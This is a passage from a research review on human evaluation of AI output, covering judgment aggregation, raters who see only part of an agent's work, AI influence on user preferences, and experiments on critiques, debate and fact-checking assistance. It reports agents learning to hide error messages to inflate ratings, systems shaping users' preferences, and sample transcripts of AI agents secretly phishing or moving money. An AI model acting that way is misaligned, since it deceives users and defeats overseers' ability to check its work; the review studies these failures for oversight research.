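The more serious problem is that the analogy takes φ as given. A criticism can change the standards of a user who is still working out what they like, whereas putting a different *y* into a formula cannot change what φ means. So the analogy shows how a person's limited judgement could determine the result of a very large evaluation, as long as that judgement already exists and stays fixed.

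### Three raters and two subtasks

Developers usually collect judgements from many people, which creates a problem even when every rater is consistent and nobody's preferences change. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe it with a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The same pattern can arise with three raters who agree that a novel should pass if, and only if, its plot is coherent *and* its prose flows:

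| | Coherent plot? | Flowing prose? | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Rater 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

A system that takes the majority answer to each subtask and then applies the agreed rule will pass the novel, although two of the three raters would reject it. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. With three subtasks, the system can pass something that every rater would reject. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Most of them think the danger is serious, most think the device would work, and most think the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee says no to one of the three, so they all reject the plan that follows from the majority answers.

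List and Pettit also proved that this defect extends beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* sets out a stronger theorem that Dietrich and List proved later. It concerns procedures that accept any consistent judgements from individuals, always give complete and consistent group judgements, settle each question only by the answers to that question, and adopt any unanimous answer. When the questions are connected as they are in the table, the only procedure that meets all four conditions is to follow the same person every time. A group can avoid this result by dropping a condition. Deriving the verdict from the subtasks drops the requirement that only people's answers about the verdict settle it.

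That isn't always a bad trade. Suppose each subtask has a right answer and three raters each get it right 80% of the time, independently. If the novel really has both qualities, voting on the parts passes it about 80% of the time and voting on the whole about 70%. If it has only one, voting on the parts wrongly passes it about 9% of the time and voting on the whole about 7%. Voting on the parts therefore passes more of the good novels but also slightly more of the bad ones. But if the raters disagree because their tastes differ, there may be no right answer to find, and most of them get a book they would have rejected.

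The dilemma arises only when there are several raters, yes-or-no answers and a rule connecting the parts to the overall verdict. It disappears if raters give numerical scores, use the same weights and average their results, because averaging the scores for each part first gives the same total as averaging the overall scores. Some current arrangements therefore probably avoid it. It could still arise in an arrangement with several raters, pass-or-fail criteria and a requirement to pass every criterion.

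### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who, unlike those in the table, see only part of what they are judging. In one example, an agent has to install graphics software, and the rater sees only a log of its commands. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. When the log contains nothing about one of the programs, the rater cannot tell whether the agent left it alone or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, a failed installation with a clean log looks better than one with visible errors, and training teaches the agent to hide errors.

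Raters can also be too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation produces no message, and the rater dislikes reading long logs. If the rater assumes that silence means the agent skipped the job, they will reward it for producing a long log despite disliking it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which the agent gives up some real value to stop the rater underestimating its work. They call the opposite problem deceptive inflation, in which the agent scores better by making the rater overestimate its work.

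In both examples the rater's preferences are fine. Let G(s) be the real value to the rater of a course of events *s*, and *o* the part of it that they see. The rater judges by

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

where B(s′ | o) is how likely the rater thinks it is that *s′* happened, given what they saw. The values in G are the rater's own, but training maximises G_obs, which also depends on the beliefs in B. Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour that looks best isn't really the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best behaviour that doesn't look best. The user with the bad summary is in the position of such a rater.

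The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that the rater's values are fixed and that the developer has unlimited comparisons. It also assumes that raters choose by a version of the Bradley–Terry formula applied to what they believe happened, which Lang and colleagues regard as optimistic about people. No developer has unlimited comparisons, and no real system is perfectly optimised, so the theorem describes what training pushes a system towards, which the system may not reach. The theorem's central condition, that raters see only part of the work, is common. For example, Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT users can rate an answer without having seen the web pages that the model read.

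Lang and colleagues assume that the AI does not directly influence what the rater observes, which fits assisted evaluation badly. This excludes, for example, an AI that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing. A separate assistant that always gives the same report on the same manuscript would fit their model, since its report is just a limited view of the manuscript. An assistant that learns from the user's reactions would not fit, and it could make things worse by learning which reports please the user.

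Lang and colleagues show that a developer can only partly correct for what raters cannot see. Even a developer who knew exactly what the rater believed in every case would be left with some ambiguity about the rater's values. For example, successful installations leave the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices reveal only an average value for the two, not the difference between them. In four small experiments with simulated raters, standard training never found the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the raters' beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

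Lang and Forré (2025) continue this work in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, using a model very close to the weighted sum above. In their version, a verdict is the sum of the features the rater *believes* are present, each multiplied by how much the rater likes it. In their example, a child named Alice rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. If we know how much of each feature Alice sees in each story, we can solve four equations for her four tastes, which are 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness, −1 for moral lessons and −2 for rule-breaking. Four ratings are enough because the stories combine the features in different enough ways.

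In their next example, a reviewer rates pieces of computer code and never notices the security flaw in one of them. The reviewer may hate security flaws, but their ratings would be the same if they loved them, because they never see one. Similarly, if an assistant never mentions originality, we couldn't learn from any number of verdicts that the user gives it a weight of 0.2. Lang and Forré show that adding one piece of code in which the reviewer does notice a flaw solves the problem, even if the reviewer still misses the original one. This is encouraging because a few well-chosen examples could protect a preference that doesn't show in most of the data.

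However, the correction works only if the developer knows what the reviewer believed about each piece of code. Lang and Forré accept that exact knowledge is unrealistic, but show that a broader model of the reviewer's beliefs can be enough if it covers the true one and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building this broader model from large AI models. An AI system would then help interpret people's verdicts, and someone would have to check its interpretation too.

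Raters' choices also depend on what they believe the AI can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference may send a clumsy car over the edge. They prove that if the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the resulting loss is at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ measures how much the future counts. With γ at 0.99, the loss could be up to 100 times the misjudgement. The proof assumes that raters choose between single steps without noise and that the system obeys every choice, and real training doesn't satisfy these assumptions. But in a study with human participants, they found that priming people's beliefs about the AI's abilities significantly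 changed their preferences. The way a system is introduced could therefore change people's verdicts without changing what they value.

### Preferences that the AI can change

All of these results treat the person's values as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, the reward for an action depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change that state, so the same person can evaluate the same action differently at different times.

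Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, but seeing them would make him a conspiracy theorist who wants more. If the system scores each action by what Bob thinks at the time, it loses 100 points for the first exposure and gains 100 for each later one. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore scores highest by converting him. That outcome is terrible by Bob's original preferences and excellent by his new ones, and no course of action is best by both.

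Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences, where the AI can switch the person from one to the other for good. If the person's average satisfaction after the switch can be higher than anything achievable without it, then every optimal system with a long enough planning horizon will influence the person. They then compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation should count, and find a problem with each:

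| Preferences that count | Main problem | Existing methods that resemble it |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy | Recommender systems trained on engagement |
| Those the person ends up with | Ignores everything they wanted before | Standard training of language models on human comparisons |
| Those the person starts with | Can lock in old preferences | Reward modelling, on one interpretation |
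| Those they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences | Some research proposals |
| Those at each moment, with no AI influence allowed | Often permits only inaction | None listed |
| Those at the present moment, ignoring the future | Can still reward quick influence, such as clickbait | Standard training of language models, on another interpretation |
| One chosen set, such as preferences corrected for bias | Someone has to choose it | Some research proposals |
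| All possible sets, each of which must prefer the AI's behaviour to inaction | Often permits only inaction | None listed |

The preferences people end up with matter most for assisted evaluation, because the user gives a verdict after reading the assistant's report. Training could produce the slanted report without anyone intending it. If training rewards the assistant and the novelist for the reader's final satisfaction, and spare books are easier for the AI to write well, training will favour reports that give the reader a taste for spare books. Collecting new verdicts might not help, because, as Carroll and colleagues note, a person whose preferences the AI has changed may express the changed preferences again.

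The general theorem fits current practice only loosely. People can change their minds back, influence doesn't always work, and much training of language models concerns single responses, which leaves little room for long plans. But even for a system that plans only one step ahead, converting Bob is the best choice if only his final preferences count. Experiments are needed to find out whether assistants shift people's preferences enough to matter. Several of the alternatives in the table also require knowing how someone's preferences would have developed without the AI. Nobody can observe this for an individual, but an experiment with a control group can estimate it on average.

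The model also doesn't distinguish legitimate influence from illegitimate influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem welcome. A pupil who hates difficult novels and comes to love them because of a good teacher could have the same numbers as Bob. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help others whose wants are changing, in ways those others find acceptable, without a theory of which wants should count.

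## Experiments in which the right verdict is known

The formal results depend heavily on what people notice. A user can only penalise a contradictory ending if they know about it, and a chain of assistants only works if somebody catches enough errors. When a task has a right answer, experimenters can measure what people notice directly by comparing people who judge alone with people who have an assistant. The catch rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that people catch, is more informative than overall accuracy because it counts only the cases where the AI is wrong. Someone who simply copied a very accurate AI would be just as accurate but would have a catch rate of zero.

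### Critiques and debates

When OpenAI announced an experiment on critiques, it said it aimed to hand over all the work of evaluation. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to point out flaws in summaries. Paid workers saw a long passage, a question about it (such as a request to describe a story's setting) and a summary that answered the question, and they listed every flaw they could find in the summary. In half the trials, they also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit.

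Help from a model increased the number of flaws that people found by about 50%. To test whether the extra flaws were real, Saunders and colleagues had some workers write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Other workers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help. The workers who planted the flaws judged 71% of the critiques of their summaries valid when the critic had help and 73% when the critic did not, so people were not just accepting whatever the model suggested.

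This was a good result for 2022, though even with help people missed more than half of the planted flaws. It is also stronger evidence about finding flaws than about reaching verdicts. With help, workers' average rating of the model's own summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale, but there was no correct rating to compare this with. The assistant was used only to find flaws, so the lower ratings could be more accurate or could reflect a longer list of complaints. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a task based on comparing answers, which is closer to what reward modelling needs, and found it harder to work with.

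OpenAI acknowledged that the task was not difficult, since people need only about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries. The models could also often detect that an answer was flawed without being able to produce a critique that explained the flaw. This problem matters more as people rely more on assistants, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap was closing in larger models.

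Another form of help is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers, ideally exposing each other's errors, and a person decides between them. In early experiments, short debates did not help people with hard reading questions, but debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI adviser, which argued for an answer that might be right or wrong, left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Guessing would give 50%, so debate took people from somewhat below chance to somewhat above it, but the groups' different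 starting points make the two results harder to compare. When AI models were the judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers who replace the human judge with a cheap model therefore risk making debate harmful to accuracy.

### Which parts of a fact-checker's work to show

An assistant can give people its conclusion, its reasons, or only the material it found. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared these options using an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind. The fact-checker searched the web, quoted passages from the pages it found, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Jain and colleagues tested it on 1,918 reliably labelled sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models.

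On its own, the fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and individual human raters were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker scored only 60.5%, and a majority vote of raters scored 71.3%. A sensible developer would send these sentences to people, but would then have to decide what help to send with them, since the fact-checker is worse at judging them than the people it is helping.

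Jain and colleagues gave one group of raters no help and nine other groups different selections of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 sentences, individual raters without help averaged 69.3% accuracy. Only the group shown search results and quoted evidence, without any reasoning or verdict, did significantly better, averaging 73.3%. Where the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, this format raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, raters scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, but the difference was not significant.

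Raters who saw everything did better than this when the fact-checker was right, reaching 84% accuracy. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help, so the full display gave no significant improvement overall. Jain and colleagues found the same over-reliance when they showed only the verdict and the confidence score. This is surprising, because the score was never above about 62% on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong, and raters had been told to read it as the chance that the verdict was correct. The verdict alone also lowered accuracy on those sentences, but not significantly. The evidence for over-reliance is therefore strongest when a verdict comes with something that supports it.

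One group saw two full AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, like a debate with a single turn. These raters neither over-relied on the AI nor benefited from it. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many of them ignored it.

Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the fact-checker decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority of raters with the quoted evidence decided the rest. The fact-checker alone scored 87.7%, and the same division with unassisted raters scored 89.3%. This is the most encouraging result for the proposal among the experiments described here, because people added something that the AI lacked, and the right kind of help let them add more. The exact figures call for caution because Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, and some of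 the raters with the evidence had practised the task in earlier rounds.

Raters improved with practice. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer helped them significantly on the difficult sentences, and they did significantly worse with the full display than alone. So a developer who finds a format that works would need to keep testing it as the raters improve.

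### Two suggested answers, or the task in pieces

Rishub Jain also led two later studies that extend this work to other tasks, so the three are not independent. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions ranging from reading comprehension and graduate-level science to spotting deception by AI assistants. Xu and colleagues offered help only on the questions where the model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, and the final analysis included 122 of these.

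In one version, raters saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Majority votes rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%. On the 46 of 122 questions that the model got right, the suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the other 76, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could easily be chance. About two-thirds of the total improvement therefore came from questions that the model got right.

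Xu and colleagues describe this pattern as over-reliance. On the 76 questions where the model's answer was wrong, raters adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, and they were right in only 22% of those cases. But the share of errors that people caught did not fall. They were catching few of these errors to begin with, and the model's second suggestion was sometimes correct.

Xu and colleagues also read through the individual questions and found that suggestions tended to help when they made an answer easier to check, for example by pointing the rater to one part of a long story. Suggestions did harm on tedious puzzles, where raters could accept a wrong suggestion instead of working out the answer. They also did harm on some questions about which caption was funny or which films were alike. Most raters working alone answered these correctly, while most who saw the suggestions got them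 wrong. These questions are close to matters of taste, but there were too few of them to support a conclusion about taste in general.

In the other version, GPT-5-mini divided each question into an average of about nine subtasks and answered them. It passed about a fifth of the subtasks to a person because its confidence was below 80%, then combined all the answers into a verdict. This resembles the division of labour in recursive reward modelling, except that the model gave the final verdict instead of the person.

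Overall accuracy was 26.3%, slightly lower than the 28.4% that people achieved alone. The method worked well for questions that required looking up several separate facts. For long stories, it raised accuracy by majority vote from 37.5% to 62.5%, but it did so by taking people out of the process. The model sent them almost none of the subtasks for those stories, and it scored the same 62.5% without them.

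The method failed completely on deception, where raters had to decide whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor talked to a user about gardening while secretly trying to get them to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten subtasks about topics such as removing weeds, choosing groundcover plants and keeping cats away, none of which concerned the tutor's behaviour. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them confidently, and sent none to a person.

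Of the 17 deception questions in the final analysis, unassisted majorities got nine right and the subtask method got none. Guessing would have got about half right, so the combined answers probably did not address the question at all. Leike and colleagues had required the division into subtasks to be exhaustive, but here it left out the only thing that mattered. A person could have answered every gardening question perfectly without changing the result, and nobody who looked only at the subtasks would have known that anything was missing. Seventeen questions is a small sample, and better instructions to the model might well fix this particular failure.

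### Level accuracy and a falling catch rate

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the three studies. In it, 416 raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. Depending on the item, they judged whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI system's message was deceptive, or whether a statement about a culture was true. For each item, three people judged alone, three with one kind of help, and three with another. The main results use the most common answer in each group of three.

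One kind of help gave raters up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. To discourage deference, Shi and colleagues randomized the order of the answers and hid the model's confidence. For the other kind, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest blank. Raters could edit the answers it filled in. Gemini also had to explain how each subtask was relevant, partly to avoid repeating the gardening problem.

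Groups without help were right on 62.5% of items, close to the 61.7% for groups with suggested answers and the 64.5% for groups with subtasks. But the catch rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with suggested answers, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks.

Overall accuracy can stay level while the catch rate falls because it averages over the items the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items. If *q₁* is people's accuracy on those items and *q₀* is the catch rate, then

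overall accuracy = 0.653 × q₁ + 0.347 × q₀

For people without help, q₁ was about 76% and q₀ was 36.7%, which gives 62.5%. With suggested answers, q₁ was about 84% and q₀ was 20.6%, which gives 61.7%. The table shows what this means for 1,000 items:

| | Right where Sonnet was right (653 items) | Right where Sonnet was wrong (347 items) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
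| Suggested answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

With suggested answers, people gained 48 correct verdicts and lost 56. The gains add little for a developer who also has Sonnet's verdicts, because Sonnet already had those items right. The 56 losses are errors people would have caught without help. For subtasks, the same calculation gives about 73 gains and 53 losses, so overall accuracy rose by two points even though people caught far fewer of Gemini's errors.

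Shi and colleagues also calculated how accurate people and AI would be together if someone could always tell which of them to believe. For Sonnet and people without help, the accuracy would be 78.0%. For Sonnet and people who have its suggestions, it would be about 72.4%, based on the figures above. In practice, nobody could tell reliably. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best rule for each, the result was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better of the two alone.

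### Correct alternatives and answers already filled in

Raters could have caught many of these errors, because the right answer was also on Sonnet's list. In those cases, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench, a dataset about deception. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, but it may have explained that answer more convincingly. In one example, an AI trading agent told its manager that it had received insider tips and had considered them in its decision. The dataset labels this message not deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. All three raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions called it deceptive, and they were less confident in that answer than the unassisted raters were in theirs.

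With subtasks, people often had little left to do. On the cultural knowledge dataset, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks. Raters formally controlled every part of the evaluation because they could edit any of these answers, but they were mostly reviewing finished work.

The drawback of help is clearest on safety tasks. People without help correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe detailed robot plans. This fell to 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on the safe plans rose. On a dataset about bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points, so a developer could reasonably want help for some tasks and not for others.

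Shi and colleagues do not treat these comparisons as causal. They collected the judgements for each kind of help in separate online studies, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random. They also counted the AI as wrong on an item when the model's separate answer to the whole question was wrong, and that answer may differ from what raters saw. On two datasets, the model that gave the separate answer could search the web, but the assistants could not. This may help explain why suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on one of those datasets.

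The analysis was also easy to get wrong. In an early version, unassisted groups had about seven votes per question on one dataset and assisted groups had about three, which made unassisted people look better than they were. On another dataset, a program discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of their formatting, which accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtasks there. Shi and colleagues found and corrected both problems, but similar mistakes could easily produce a difference of a point or two in overall accuracy.

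The fall in the catch rate is harder to attribute to weaker raters in the assisted groups. Accuracy in those groups rose where the AI was right and fell where it was wrong, as it would if people were moving towards the AI's answers. Weaker raters should have been less accurate on all kinds of item. A randomised version of the study would show how much of the change the help caused.

### When help costs people their catches

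The three studies give quite different catch rates. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people without help and the second is for people with it:

| Study and kind of help | Accuracy where the AI was right | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, evidence without a verdict | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, two suggested answers | 43.5% → 60.9% | 19.3% → 24.6% |
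| Xu and colleagues, subtasks | 43.5% → 35.8% | 19.3% → 20.5% |
| Shi and colleagues, up to three suggested answers | 76% → 84% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Shi and colleagues, subtasks | 78% → 89% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

None of the changes in catch rate in the first three rows is statistically significant. In Xu and colleagues' study, the questions were so hard that people working alone caught fewer than a fifth of the errors, so help could not lower the rate much. In Jain and colleagues' study, people caught most errors alone, and the format in the table hid the AI's conclusions from them. Shi and colleagues' raters could catch a fair number of errors alone, and they saw the AI's answers. This suggests that help lowers the catch rate when people can catch some errors alone and the assistant shows them its conclusions. The over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found with the full display fits this explanation.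 But the studies also differ in their tasks, models and raters, and none tested the explanation directly.

The studies also used paid online workers who were not experts in the topics. Xu and colleagues point out that experts might do much better on the scientific questions. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. Neither of their methods did this.

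A more accurate AI would make the problem harder to see. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, to leave room for people to contribute. Suppose the AI were right on 95% of items, and people's accuracy on each kind of item stayed as it was with and without Sonnet's suggestions. The AI's suggestions would then raise overall accuracy from about 74% to about 80%. That would look like a clear success, even though people would catch only a fifth of the AI's errors when they could have caught more than a third.

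### What a right answer leaves out

These experiments apply directly to the user with the bad summary. A falling catch rate means that more verdicts fail to reflect the rater's preferences, as when a rater who cares about safety misses the danger in a robot's plan. The catch rate doesn't measure where those preferences came from, which was the problem with the slanted report.

Mistaken deference is also harder to identify in matters of preference. On a factual question, it makes sense to move towards an adviser who is right more often than you are, even though you will sometimes adopt its errors, because your answers will be better overall. But the adviser's record on facts is not a reason to adopt its taste when the question is which novel you would rather read.

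For the same reason, the format that worked best for Jain and colleagues may not solve the problem. Their fact-checker withheld its verdict but still chose which passages to quote. That choice does not change the right answer to a factual question, but it can help create a preference that someone is still forming, even if every passage is accurate. A briefing that emphasises pace and economy might have the same effect.

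Researchers who need to know the right answers also tend to exclude the judgements that the proposal reserves for people. Shi and colleagues required labels that were at least 90% accurate, and Xu and colleagues required answers that someone could verify. Jain and colleagues note that there may be no good way to label moral reasoning questions reliably. They also argue, much as Bridgers and colleagues do, that humans are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences.

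The results on Attune, one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, are a problem for that argument. Each item contains two replies from an AI assistant, and the right answer is the one that the person in the original conversation preferred. On the test items, groups of three raters without help were right 46.1% of the time, Gemini 48.8% and Sonnet 53.4%, where chance is 50%. The raters did not see the earlier parts of the conversations, which may have made the task much harder, but being human gave them no advantage in judging what another human wanted. The definition covers people's own preferences, but a rater hired to judge replies for other users is usually guessing at someone else's.

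In one Attune item, a user worries that writing for streaming audiences has changed the art. The first reply engages with the user's point and ends with a question, while the second opens with general reassurance. The user had preferred the first reply, and all three raters without help chose it too. The raters with subtasks saw a question from Gemini about which reply gave a "more empathetic and detailed validation of the user's concern". Gemini had filled in the second reply as the answer and also named it as better overall. All three of these raters chose the second reply.

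Shi and colleagues count those three verdicts as errors because they differ from the user's choice. If the raters had been asked which reply they themselves preferred, there would have been no right answer to compare their verdicts with. Gemini might have drawn their attention to a quality they do value, or persuaded them to value reassurance more than they otherwise would. Either would produce the same three verdicts, so a catch rate cannot distinguish between them.

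## Studies of how people arrive at a preference while judging

Someone who asks an AI assistant to evaluate a novel is supposed to keep their own view of what makes a novel good. They can do so if they already had such a view or could form one without evaluating the novel themselves. Psychologists have studied how often people have settled views of this kind since the 1960s. More recently, researchers have observed people grading the output of AI systems, where whether the graders have settled views affects what the systems learn.

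### Answers without a settled opinion behind them

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the older research relevant to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models using people's comparisons. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same survey question months apart gave essentially random answers. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people may choose A over B but give B the higher rating, and describing a 90% survival rate as a 10% mortality rate changes their choices. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that the utility theory behind reward models assumes stable preferences, while real ones drift during and after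 labelling.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such instability in two sets of human ratings. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to an AI's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The first rater probably had no preference, and would lose nothing by leaving the rating to an AI. The second may have seen the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other, and both views are reasonable.

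Most ratings were steadier than this. When raters scored the harmfulness of two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, their scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone whose answers vary, but who picks A in 75% of contexts, still has a weak preference for A. They also accept that a developer can defensibly use that preference in training, as long as the variation comes from real considerations and not from wording or order.

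### Criteria that people find by grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched people work out their standards for judging a model's output. They built a tool in which an AI suggests criteria and writes automatic checks for them while the user grades some outputs as good or bad. The tool then keeps the checks that best match the user's grades. Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried it on a simple task, where a model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each one.

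Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they developed many of them while grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and saw two kinds: participants added criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants first required every item the model extracted to be a proper noun, then decided after seeing more outputs that it was enough for most of them to be. Another had to work out whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

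The two participants with the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was stricter than they wanted, or they may have lowered their standards to what the model could manage. Their grades would look the same either way. Similarly, eight of the nine participants were pleased to find that the AI's suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, but they could have said this whether they already had those criteria in mind or adopted them from the list. One participant welcomed the suggestions as a cure for writer's block, which suggests that this person did not start with a complete list of criteria.

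Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because the criteria depended on the outputs and a new model produces new outputs. They compare this to courts, which keep refining their standards as cases arrive. That seems plausible, but their study can't show it, because it observed only nine people in single sessions of about an hour. Some designers already assume that criteria drift will happen. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), for example, presents a scoring tool that derives criteria from the user's engagement with outputs instead of asking for them up front.

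### Refinement or overfitting

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) examines how people's criteria change after they see AI answers. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used services like theirs. Each participant read a request, such as one for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI answers and revised or added to their criteria.

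The experts had firm views before they saw any answers. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to contain less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre. Other preferences appeared only after the experts read the answers. The dietitians had written no criteria about whether the answer was easy to understand, but then wrote or revised an average of 4.2 such criteria each.

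Some of the new criteria were responses to mistakes in the answers. After an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added that answers should not include them. Other criteria were based on what an answer happened to do. After one answer began by saying that a product was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian wanted answers to say "right away" whether a product was ideal. The criteria of experts and lay people became more alike, and so did those of five language models given the same exercise, as all of them picked up features of the same answers.

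Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine criteria drift and how much resembles overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. Their study cannot separate the two, because everyone in a subject area read the same three answers. As with different briefings, the test would be to give different groups different answers and see whether their criteria converge. The rule against the paleo diet looks like refinement, since the dietitian had to know something the answer got wrong. But the language models' criteria also moved towards the answers, so new criteria alone do not show that someone has discovered what they want.

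Szymanski and colleagues advise developers to collect experts' criteria before showing them any output, and to bring the experts back for a slow review if they have the resources. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study said the tool should instead make everyone look at 20 examples first. A developer could collect one list of criteria before showing examples and another afterward. Comparing the lists would at least show which criteria came from the examples.

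### Defending a choice one did not make

If people form preferences while judging, they may also lose track of them. In the first experiment on choice blindness, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs before the explanation, and people reported only 13% of the swaps, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*.

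In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried this with the kind of comparisons that developers use to train AI models. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained some of their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the response they had not chosen, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

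One participant had chosen an explanation that connected the name "morning star" for Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, in which Lucifer was described as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. In 21% of all swaps, people gave reasons that fitted the swapped response. More often, their reasons fitted the response they had originally chosen (34.5%) or were too vague to match to either response (35.5%), such as "Good response. I like it". A group of language models sorted most of the reasons, with manual checks. The reasons that fitted the original choice suggest that people often remembered something of it even though they did not object to the swap. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also reports evidence, based partly on measurements of people's pupils, that they detect some swaps without saying so.

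Wu's experiment shows that people's explanations are weak evidence that a recorded preference is theirs. They may be weakest for close calls, since *People confabulate with high confidence* links invented reasons to decisions with weak internal support, and notes that people often have reasonable insight into what drives their decisions. The 91% figure is not an error rate for training data, because in ordinary labelling nobody swaps the responses and the system records what the person clicked. Wu's participants also had to remember two unfamiliar texts without seeing them side by side, and nobody asked them to choose again, so the experiment does not measure how stable their original choices were.

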